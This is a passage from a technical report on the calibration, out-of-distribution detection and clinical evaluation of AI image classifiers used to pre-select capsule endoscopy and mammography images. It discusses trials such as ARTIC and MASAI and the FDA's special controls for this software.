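Training is part of the reason. The loss −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score for the correct label, keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training goes on enlarging a network's raw outputs even for images it already classifies correctly. In a network with two categories, raw outputs of 1 and 0 give a top score of 0.73, and tripling both raises it to 0.95. The higher score doesn't reflect better accuracy, because tripling the outputs leaves the winning category unchanged.

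Softmax also has no way to express "none of these". A network with four organ categories must divide a total score of 1 among them even if the image shows no organ. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its mean score for the label "grasper" was 79% on frames like those in its training data, but 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, which show different instruments. The network seems to have used "grasper" as a default for any instrument that fitted no other category.

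### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between mean score and share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images:

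$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{mean score}_b\big|$$

Here is a hypothetical classifier tested on 1,000 images.

| Score of the chosen category | Images | Mean score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.03, or 0.046. Because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the scores overstate the classifier's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average.

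A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. If 5% of frames show a lesion, a program that calls every frame normal with a score of 0.95 has an ECE of zero and finds no lesions. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, as Kina and Petersen found when a shortcut made scores too high for patients with a chest drain and too low for those without.

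### Confidence at a second hospital

Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration for the two chest X-ray networks trained on Stanford images and tested on Boston ones. For collapsed lungs, the DenseNet had the higher AUROC at Stanford (0.935 against 0.914) and the ResNet had the higher AUROC in Boston (0.836 against 0.810). This reversal did not occur for fluid around the lung or among the 147 Boston images that showed no other disease.

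The ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) for fluid around the lung rose from 0.100 at Stanford to 0.181 in Boston, while its ECE for collapsed lungs fell from 0.080 to 0.022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network had been underconfident at Stanford and that the higher prevalence of collapsed lungs in Boston (5.9% against 3.5%) offset this. But a difference of 2.4 percentage points in prevalence seems too small to explain a fall of 5.8 points in ECE. Only about seven of the 202 Stanford images showed a collapsed lung, and small samples inflate ECE because chance gaps between predicted and observed rates add to it in either direction. The same bias would make the Stanford figure for fluid too high, so the true rise would be larger than reported.

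The average of 0.022 is low mainly because most patients in Boston had no collapsed lung, and the ResNet classified many of these easy cases correctly. When it was wrong about a collapsed lung there, its mean confidence was 0.83.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by a constant *T* that developers fit on held-out images. Fitting on the Stanford images gave values of *T* between 0.75 and 0.82, which push scores towards 0 and 1. With a *T* of 0.75, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.94. In Boston, the correction left ECE almost unchanged and raised the networks' mean confidence in their wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease. For the ResNet and fluid around the lung, that confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.76. This increase follows from the arithmetic, because dividing by a number below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong,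 though Zhang and colleagues present it as a consistent pattern. The study does show that a correction fitted at one hospital can be no help, and possibly harmful, at another.

This matters for any threshold that a manufacturer fixes before release. Suppose a gate discards frames whose score for "abnormal" is below 0.05, and the manufacturer expects at most one in 20 of the frames just below that threshold to be abnormal. An ECE of 0.18 at a new hospital means that scores there are off by 18 percentage points on average. If scores near the threshold are too low by that much, about 23% of the frames just below it are abnormal. The ECE doesn't show whether this is the case, because it gives neither the direction of the error nor its size at any particular score. To find out, someone has to label a sample of local frames from just below the threshold.

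### Declining the least certain cases

In selective prediction, a device answers only when its confidence exceeds a set limit. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) cites work on the idea from 1957. Coverage is the share of cases the device answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the limit lowers coverage and should lower risk.

The table applies this to the 1,000 images above and to a second hypothetical case. In the second case, a new camera doesn't change the scores or the total number of errors, but most of the errors are now in the top bin.

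| Images answered | Wrong answers, original camera | Wrong answers, new camera |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 147 (14.7%) | 147 (14.7%) |
| 900, with scores above 0.7 | 102 (11.3%) | 142 (15.8%) |
| 700, with scores above 0.9 | 42 (6.0%) | 126 (18.0%) |

Declining 30% of the images from the original camera cuts the device's error rate by more than half. The device declines just as many images from the new camera, but its answers get worse, and this difference cannot be detected from the confidence scores.

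When a gate declines to classify an image, it must pass the image on to the reader. If the gate has two categories and a single score, this is the same as moving the threshold so that fewer images are discarded, which the manufacturer could already do without selective prediction. Selective prediction also cannot prevent the loss of lesions that the network scores as normal with high confidence, which are the ones a gate loses. A measure of uncertainty separate from the score might do better.

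The most favourable evidence for such a measure comes from breast screening. The Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study of 41,469 past examinations from one Dutch screening unit. The model, which was commercial according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, gave each examination a cancer score and an uncertainty rating. The model's decision was used alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the remaining examinations. The researchers set the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested those thresholds on data from the other half.

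The model's output was rated certain for 38% of examinations. Its AUROC was 0.96 on these and 0.87 on the others, so the rating separated easier cases from harder ones. The combined strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled about as many women. It would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had caught, an early one in a 52-year-old woman. The model classified her examination as normal with a rating of certain, and one of her two radiologists had also passed it. The uncertain cases were more often from younger women with dense breasts, so the strategy would save less work in a clinic that sees many of them.

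Both halves of that study came from the same unit, so it does not show what happens after a shift. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained five copies of a network from different random starting points to judge whether a thyroid lump was cancerous. If the copies disagreed too much, or their average score was middling, the system sent the image to a radiologist. Otherwise it suggested either a biopsy or no biopsy. They set every cutoff using one public image collection, then applied the system unchanged to another.

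| | Original collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Answered by the system | 3,443 | 227 |
| Wrong among those answered | 162 (4.7%) | 83 (36.6%) |

The system declined twice as often on the second collection as on the first, yet its answers were wrong nearly eight times as often. If it had answered all 614 images in the second collection, 33.2% of the answers would have been wrong. The 227 images it answered were therefore no easier than the 387 it declined, so declining no longer protected against wrong answers.

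Some of the drop comes from a change in prevalence, since cancers made up 71% of the first collection and 38% of the second. That change alone would have lowered the share of biopsy suggestions that were correct from 95% to about 83%, but it fell to 62%. All 83 errors were biopsies suggested for benign lumps. The system suggested no biopsy for only six images. All six lumps were benign, but six correct answers are compatible with a true error rate as high as 39%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk when a system has answered fewer than 50 cases.

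### Methods for detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach is to ignore the classifier's confidence and check whether the image resembles the training data. Researchers call an image out-of-distribution if it does not. Some of these images are far from the training data, such as a different kind of scan, and are easy for a person to spot. Others are near it, such as an ordinary-looking frame showing a disease that the training data lacked. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes creating near cases for a test by leaving whole categories of disease out of the training data.

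Many detectors measure distance in feature space. They take the features that the classifier computes for a new image and compare them with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by how much that feature normally varies:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of features, μ is their average for a category in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a new image is 5 away from the average on both. That is an unremarkable half a standard deviation for the first feature but an extreme five for the second, so the distance is about 5. Such methods can detect a new stain or scanner, but they miss anything the features don't capture.

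Reconstruction methods use a separate network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. If the network rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. This can reveal a large foreign object without any labels, but a small lesion barely changes the average error. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels fills 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image. Even if the error on those pixels is ten times the error on the rest, the average rises by less than 2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between frames. A network that rebuilds images well may also reproduce the lesion accurately, in which case the error doesn't reveal it.

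Ensembles, like the five thyroid networks, use disagreement between networks as a sign of uncertainty. Networks with different starting points tend to give different answers when the training images don't determine one. But shared training data can push them all towards the same wrong answer, which is a common-cause failure. In the thyroid study, disagreement was also worse than the ensemble's average score at identifying errors in the original collection. Sadib and colleagues had chosen disagreement in advance because their hypothesis concerned it, and they report the unfavourable comparison.

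Decision-region analysis tests the classifier before release. The analyst blends three images from the same category in many different proportions and records how the classifier labels the blends. If it often labels blends of abnormal images as normal, but rarely labels blends of normal images as abnormal, it is biased toward "normal" and will probably label unfamiliar images as normal too. This is the dangerous bias for a gate, and ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal it. However, the blends are not realistic patient images, and the method cannot warn a reader that the image on the screen is unfamiliar.

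### A benchmark of 24 detectors

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors that developers can add to a finished classifier. They used 14 datasets in three settings: microscope images of tumour tissue, the gallbladder videos, and brain scans. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for telling familiar images from similar but unfamiliar ones, such as images of another type of tumour, other instruments or a brain with a stroke.

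| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours, late features | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, late features | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| ViM, late features and raw outputs | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The classifier's own confidence was barely better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. On the robotic surgery frames, methods that rely on confidence did worse than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.34, so they usually ranked an unfamiliar frame as more familiar than a familiar one. ViM did much better, but with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted an average of 49% of unfamiliar ones.

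Gutbrod and colleagues mark the strong result in the last row as potentially misleading. That detector uses early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it is very good at detecting a change of scanner or stain, and most of the unfamiliar datasets came from different equipment. Its performance dropped sharply on a set of tissue images that came from the same scanner and institution as the training data and differed only in tumour type. That set most closely resembles the case hospitals fear, a new disease imaged with the usual equipment. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the detectors on sample images from the same unfamiliar datasets they used for the test, which a manufacturer cannot do for a disease or camera that nobody has anticipated.

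Far images were not always easier to detect than near ones. In the surgery setting, the far images showed bowel polyps and eye operations, which a person could easily tell from gallbladder operations. ViM's AUROC on them was 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

Surgical smoke was hard to detect for a different reason. A moderate amount of it often covers only the background, while the classifier is meant to identify instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier's features therefore contain little information about the smoke, so a detector that uses those features has little evidence of it. Missing the smoke may be harmless if the instrument remains visible. A lesion that the features don't capture is more worrying, because the classifier misses it and the detector doesn't flag the image as unusual.

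### Putting a detector in front of a gate

A detector can be added to recognise the unfamiliar images on which gates fail, but the detector is itself a learned gate. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes detectors as filters that remove irrelevant images before the diagnostic software runs, such as a chest X-ray sent to a retinal screening system by mistake. Removing the X-ray is harmless, but an image of a rare tumour is also unfamiliar, and a filter that discards unfamiliar images will discard it too. The detector reduces risk only if a person reviews the images it flags.

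A limit that accepts 95% of familiar frames would flag about 2,500 frames in an ordinary capsule recording of 50,000, 25 times as many as TOP100 shows the reader. A limit that flags fewer frames saves reading time but accepts more unfamiliar ones.

Many of a gate's misses also occur in familiar types of images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, studied subtle hip fractures, a type that was present in the data but hard to see. If a gate misses 50 lesions, 10 of them in unfamiliar images, a detector that flags 80% of unfamiliar images would recover about eight and leave 42.

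Even those eight depend on the detector and the gate failing independently. For example, the gate on its own might discard 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar frames with lesions, and the detector might flag 800 of the 1,000. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the gate's, it flags 160 of the 200 and 40 are lost. But it could instead flag only 80 of the 200, along with 720 of the other 800. It still flags 800 frames in total, but now 120 are lost. As with a pair of classifiers, only a test of both components on the same recordings can distinguish these cases. The result will hold only for the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test, and nobody can list all the kinds that a hospital will meet.

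A detector that does not use the classifier's features is less likely to fail on the same images as the classifier. Gutbrod and colleagues propose comparing input images directly with the training data, and cite earlier work in which simple brightness checks did about as well as methods that used deeper layers. Checking the camera model and software version recorded with each image is even simpler, and detects some changes before the classifier runs.

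Detectors are probably more useful for noticing that a site has changed than for judging single images. At the strictest setting in the thyroid study, half of the images should have passed the limit on disagreement, but only 126 of the 614 in the second collection did. At that rate, about 10 of the first 50 images would have passed instead of 25, a shortfall of more than four standard errors. A hospital that kept count would have known within 50 images that the system was working outside the conditions its developers had set it for, even though the individual answers were not a reliable warning. In capsule endoscopy, the hospital should count patients rather than frames, since frames from one recording resemble each other. Such a count would not detect a single rare tumour.

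## The clinician as a safeguard

The usual reply to the single-point-of-failure argument is that the software only assists and a clinician makes the diagnosis. According to the FDA summary, ProScan's indications for use, for example, make the clinician responsible for assessing the software's findings "through review of the entire video, as clinically appropriate". A clinician who reviews the entire video can still find a lesion that the software overlooked.

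For this safeguard to work, the clinician must be able to see the images that the software set aside, have time to look at them, and judge them independently of the software. Suppose a clinician opens the full recording for half of all patients, views all of it in 80% of those cases, and then recognises 60% of the lesions that the software missed. The clinician recovers 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%, of the missed lesions.

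### The ARTIC trial

The ARTIC trial tested how experts perform when ProScan selects the images they see. Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (*AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, 2024) enrolled 137 patients whose anaemia was still unexplained after conventional upper and lower endoscopy, and analysed 133. A physician at the patient's own hospital first read each recording in the ordinary way. A physician at another hospital, who did not know the first result, then read it with ProScan. A board of five experts compared the two readings and settled disagreements. The trial counted only lesions with a moderate or high potential to bleed.

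The FDA summary states that the assisted readers received the software's output and could overrule it, but does not state whether they watched the rest of the video. The paper makes clear that they did not. ProScan hid every frame in which it had found nothing, so the readers saw only the frames it selected. This cut the average recording from 28,810 images to 1,199, about 4% of the original.

| | Standard reading | AI-assisted reading | Expert board |
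|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a significant lesion, of 133 | 83 (62.4%) | 98 (73.7%) | 105 (78.9%) |
| Patients missed, of the board's 105 | 22 | 7 | |
| Patients with a high-risk lesion | 55 | 58 | 65 |
| Patients with a high-risk lesion missed, of 65 | 10 | 7 | |
| Significant lesions found | 236 | 320 | 364 |
| Mean reading time for the small bowel | 33.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes | |

The percentages in the first row are calculated from the counts. The FDA summary lists the board's yield as 78.2%, but 105 of 133 is 78.9%. The paper's abstract gives 82 patients for standard reading, but its main text gives 83.

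AI-assisted reading missed 15 fewer patients than standard reading, but most of that advantage came from patients with only moderate-risk lesions. Standard readers missed 22 patients, 12 of whom had only moderate-risk lesions, while assisted readers missed seven, all of whom had high-risk lesions. Among patients with high-risk lesions, standard readers therefore missed 10 and assisted readers missed seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spada and colleagues had planned to show that assisted reading was at most one percentage point worse at finding patients with high-risk lesions. They could not, because the confidence interval ran from 3.8 points worse to 8.3 points better. They also acknowledge that the moderate-risk group included red spots, which doctors now consider clinically irrelevant.

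### Who missed the lesions

The board found that 42 of the 44 lesions that assisted readers missed had been in the shortened video. In the seven missed patients, ProScan had drawn a box around the lesion, and the reader overlooked or dismissed it. ProScan had removed the other two lesions, a benign growth of blood vessels and a red spot, from the video, so no assisted reader could have found them. They were found only because another physician had read the full recording, which would not happen in a clinic that relied on assisted reading alone.

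Spada and colleagues calculate from these results that ProScan retained 362 of 364 lesions, a sensitivity of 99.5%. But an assisted reader had found 320 of those lesions among the frames ProScan selected, so ProScan could not have missed them. A fairer test uses only the 236 lesions that standard readers found in the full recordings. ProScan kept 234 of these, or 99.2%, with a 95% interval from about 97% to 99.9%, assuming the lesions are independent. This is a very good result for a gate, although it covers only lesions that an unaided physician noticed. The trial did not count ProScan's false alarms and, according to the FDA summary, did not establish how the software performs without a clinician.

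The reference standard has the same limitation. According to the FDA summary, assisted reading found every patient whom standard reading had missed, so the board added none of its own. Its 105 patients must therefore consist of 76 found by both readings, 22 found only with AI and 7 found only without it. If the two readings missed patients independently, both would have missed about two other patients (22 × 7 / 76), and as with SEE-AI the true number is probably higher.

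The five board members were also among the 22 readers, though they did not know whose reading they were judging. Three of them received fees for this work from AnX Robotica, one of the companies that supplied the capsule system.

Every reader in the ARTIC study had experience with more than 500 capsule recordings. The FDA noted that less experienced clinicians might rely too much on the software. *From macroscopic screening to microscopic characterization* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cites a Japanese study in which AI raised detection of breaks in the bowel lining from 47% to 55% among trainees and from 84% to 87% among experts. Trainees with AI still found far fewer breaks than experts without it. The ARTIC results also may not apply to tumours, since 86 of the 105 patients had blood-vessel lesions or bleeding as their main diagnosis and only three had a polyp or tumour.

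### Reviewing everything or saving time

ProScan is meant to shorten reading, but the limitations in the FDA summary state that the clinician "should always carefully review the entire video". At the reading speeds in ARTIC, reviewing the selected frames and then the whole small bowel would take a physician 37.5 minutes (3.8 + 33.7), 11% longer than reading without the software. The software saves about 30 minutes only if the physician skips the full review.

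The SEE-AI readers watched the whole video with the boxes switched on and saved about four minutes per examination. In a smaller study of 87 Chinese patients, ProScan cut reading time from 58 to 21 minutes, but the FDA summary does not state how much of each video the two readers watched.

The phrase "as clinically appropriate" in the indications seems to allow a physician to skip the full review for some patients. But the physician would have to choose those patients after seeing only the selected frames, which contain no sign of any lesion the gate has removed.

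The best argument for relying on the selected frames is that full reading also fails often. Standard readers in ARTIC missed 22 of 105 patients (21%), even though they were experts who saw every image and knew the patient's history. Zhang and Zhang list two other comparisons. In a study of 100 patients, sensitivity was 67% with conventional reading and 95% with AI. In a study of 330 recordings, it was 78.2% with conventional reading and 97.5% with AI. A clinic that gave up assisted reading to avoid the gate's omissions would probably miss more patients overall.

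Fatigue may explain the poor results of full reading, but ARTIC did not measure it. Reading speed may also explain them. Under the protocol, standard readers watched the small bowel at 10 frames a second and assisted readers watched the selected frames at 2 to 5, so each selected frame stayed on the screen two to five times as long.

These misses also show that a full review is an imperfect safeguard. A physician who misses 21% of patients in ordinary reading will probably do worse on the lesions the software missed, since many of them are likely to be faint or partly hidden.

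Giordano and colleagues recommend a full review after every negative TOP100 result, which would keep most of the time saved. In ARTIC, 35 of the 133 assisted readings were negative. Reading those 35 in full would bring the average to 3.8 + (35/133) × 33.7, or about 12.7 minutes, preserving about 21 of the 30 minutes saved. Standard readers had found the lesion in all seven of the missed patients, so following the rule would have identified all 105 patients. In practice the results would be somewhat worse, because the 105 include only patients identified by at least one of the two readings. The calculation also relies on a different physician for the second reading, and a physician who has just found nothing in the selected frames may search the full recording less carefully.

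### Comparing readers with and without AI

ARTIC cannot isolate the effect of the software because the two readings also differed in who did them, how quickly, and what the reader knew about the patient. Researchers use several study designs to separate such effects.

| Design | What researchers do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same readers, with and without AI | Each reader judges the same images both ways | Differences between readers cancel out | Readers may remember images, and no patient depends on the result |
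| Crossover | Half the readers start with AI and half without, then they swap | Memory and practice affect both methods equally | The setting is still artificial |
| Paired readings | Different readers judge each patient's images, one with AI and one without | Needs few patients | Doctors know both results when they treat the patient |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which method each patient gets | Can compare what later happens to patients | Needs many patients |

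The first design often shows small gains. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity on mammograms from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. Such studies can underestimate radiologists. In the pooled results that the recommendations cite, AI alone had an AUROC of 0.87 on standard mammograms in reader studies, compared with 0.81 for human readers. But AI did no better than radiologists when compared with their readings from actual screening, perhaps because radiologists work differently when a real patient is waiting for the result.

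Paired designs need fewer patients because each patient serves as their own comparison. A randomised trial would need about 530 patients, four times as many as ARTIC analysed, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between yields of 62.4% and 73.7%. But a paired study cannot show what would have happened to the seven patients if their doctors had received only the assisted result.

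### When the software is wrong

Even when a clinician can see every image, the software may affect where the clinician looks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without enough checking. With a gate or a marker, a lack of output is more dangerous, because an unmarked stretch of video looks safe.

Most direct evidence comes from small experiments. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which doctors' eyes moved less when polyp-detection software was running, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected help from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews further experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even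 physicians who had been taught about AI. Sánchez concludes that these studies are too few and too limited to establish the size of the effect.

A study can easily overlook automation bias because good software is seldom wrong. Suppose software marks 95% of lesions and a physician confirms 96% of the marked ones. If the physician also finds 80% of the unmarked lesions, overall sensitivity is 95.2%. If trust in the software lowers that 80% to 30%, overall sensitivity falls only to 92.7%. The physician now finds fewer than half as many of the lesions the software misses, but a trial of ARTIC's size would be unlikely to detect the 2.5-percentage-point drop in overall sensitivity. To measure the effect, researchers have to include enough lesions that the software misses and report the readers' results on them separately. ARTIC had two such lesions, and its assisted readers could not see either.

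The ARTIC readers seem to have assessed the software's marks critically. They reported no lesion that the board rejected, although ProScan had raised at least one false alarm in 63% of normal patients in its earlier standalone test. Their misses suggest instead that a reader who gets used to dismissing boxes may also dismiss one around a real lesion, since there are about 1,200 selected frames per patient, many of them presumably harmless.

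### Loss of skill

A physician who relies on software for months may also become worse at working without it. This would weaken the safeguard for every patient, including those examined when the software is unavailable.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate before and after the centres introduced the software. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous polyp or cancer.

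| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

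However, the patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. If the later patients were at lower risk, both later rates would be lower, which could explain why even doctors with AI found fewer adenomas than the same doctors had without it. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

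The Polish results also make randomised trials harder to interpret. Comparing only the two later groups would suggest that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. If exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at detection without it, part of that gain would come from a weakened comparison group. Randomising patients does not prevent this when the same doctors treat both groups.

A later trial in Norway did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used GI Genius. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% before to 39.5% during and was 36.3% after. After adjustment,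 neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's results as reassuring.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a smaller effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian one excludes polyps under 5 mm, which are easy to overlook and may be the first that a doctor with declining skill would miss.

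Neither study tested capsule readers, for whom the risk could be greater. A doctor using GI Genius still searches the whole picture during every examination, but a capsule reader who sees only selected frames no longer practises searching a full recording.

### MASAI: a gate tested on patient outcomes

Breast screening provides the strongest test of a gate, because researchers followed the patients long enough for missed cancers to appear. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading by one or two radiologists, depending on a score from AI software. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions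 of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

Images with low scores go to one reader instead of two, which is much safer than discarding them. Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by 44.2%, which implies that about 12% of examinations had two readers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening.

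| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the AI system met this criterion because the upper limit of the interval was just below 1.20. The rate probably did not rise much, but the trial does not show that it fell.

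The increase in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than in the comparison group, but only 0.21 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. Some of these women probably benefited because the next screening would have found their cancer at a later stage. Others may have had a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed them. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

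MASAI tested score-based assignment to one or two readers together with the software's marks, so it cannot show whether one reader would have been enough without the marks. The assignment does make errors. In a retrospective Norwegian study of the software version used in MASAI, 12.9% of screen-detected cancers and 55% of interval cancers scored below 10, so the MASAI rule would have assigned each of them to a single radiologist.

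Endoscopy has little evidence on patient outcomes. Lopez Dominici and Wallace (2026), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, find that most studies in the field still measure substitutes such as detection rates. ARTIC did not follow patients to see whether finding more lesions improved their health.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another breast screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read the mammograms independently, without seeing the AI result. A high AI score sent an examination to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, interval 1.00 to 1.09).

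Capsule clinics could adapt either approach. A physician could read the whole recording before switching on the boxes, or the clinic could use the software to select recordings for a second full reading. Neither would reduce reading time to four minutes, because a physician would still read every recording in full.

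## What regulators ask for and what recalls show

A regulator must authorize capsule software for sale before a clinic can decide how far to rely on it. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind many of its decisions, so outsiders can compare what it asked for with what the manufacturer delivered. Once a device is on sale, most of the public evidence comes from recalls and from reports by people who noticed a problem. These sources are more likely to reveal visible faults than findings that a gate missed without anyone noticing.

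### Three routes to the US market

The FDA places devices in class I, II or III according to risk. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, usually need premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies.

A 510(k) requires less. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this.

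De Novo classification is for a new type of device that has no predicate but does not need premarket approval. ProScan used this route in 2023. In a corrected order, the FDA (2024) put ProScan in class II and set "special controls", which are binding requirements for one type of device. Manufacturers of similar software can later submit a 510(k) with ProScan as the predicate, but they have to meet the same controls. One De Novo decision can therefore set the standard of evidence for a group of products.

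FDA rules do not require tests on patients for most AI devices coming to market, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that manufacturers instead cite earlier devices that had no AI. By the time of the report, the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, twice as many as by the end of 2022.

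The agency also had fewer specialists to review them. Current and former staff said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads nearly doubled. A government spokesperson told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

### The special controls for capsule software

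The ProScan order created a new regulation, 21 CFR 876.1540, for software that analyses recorded capsule videos. Its special controls require manufacturers to:

- test on patients, image sources and image quality representative of actual use, with a clinically justified reference standard
- take the test data from different sites than the training data
- report results with full tables of correct and incorrect answers, broken down by study site, demographic group and camera system
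- test the algorithm alone, without a clinician
- supply software verification, validation and a hazard analysis
- warn users against overreliance, and tell them to review the software's findings and any lack of findings
- collect further data after sale, unless the FDA decides that the evidence before sale is sufficient

Testing at separate sites can show that a network is recognising hospitals instead of disease, and reporting results for each camera model can show that the network performs worse on one of them.

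However, the controls set no minimum sensitivity. The FDA weighs each product's benefits against its risks, so two products in the class could have very different miss rates. The regulation also lists results by patient, lesion and image only as examples of suitable measures, so manufacturers have some room to omit one.

The controls are all tests, documents or warnings, and none requires a second safeguard, such as independent software that checks the frames a gate removes. Testing can measure how often a gate loses a lesion, but only the labelling warnings could lead a user to recover it. By the reasoning of the single-fault rules, a warning is a weak control unless the manufacturer shows that users act on it.

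### What the FDA left until after ProScan's sale

ProScan went on sale with no result in its FDA summary for the algorithm alone at hospitals known to be new to it. The standalone test drew patients from the same collection as the training data, and the summary does not report that the two groups came from different hospitals. The ARTIC trial used new hospitals, but it tested physicians working with the software.

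The two sets of patients also differed in ways that are hard to separate. The company recorded every patient in the training and standalone sets as Asian, while ARTIC took place in Europe and did not record ethnicity. The FDA acknowledged that it could not tell how well these studies covered differences between populations, such as how common each type of lesion is.

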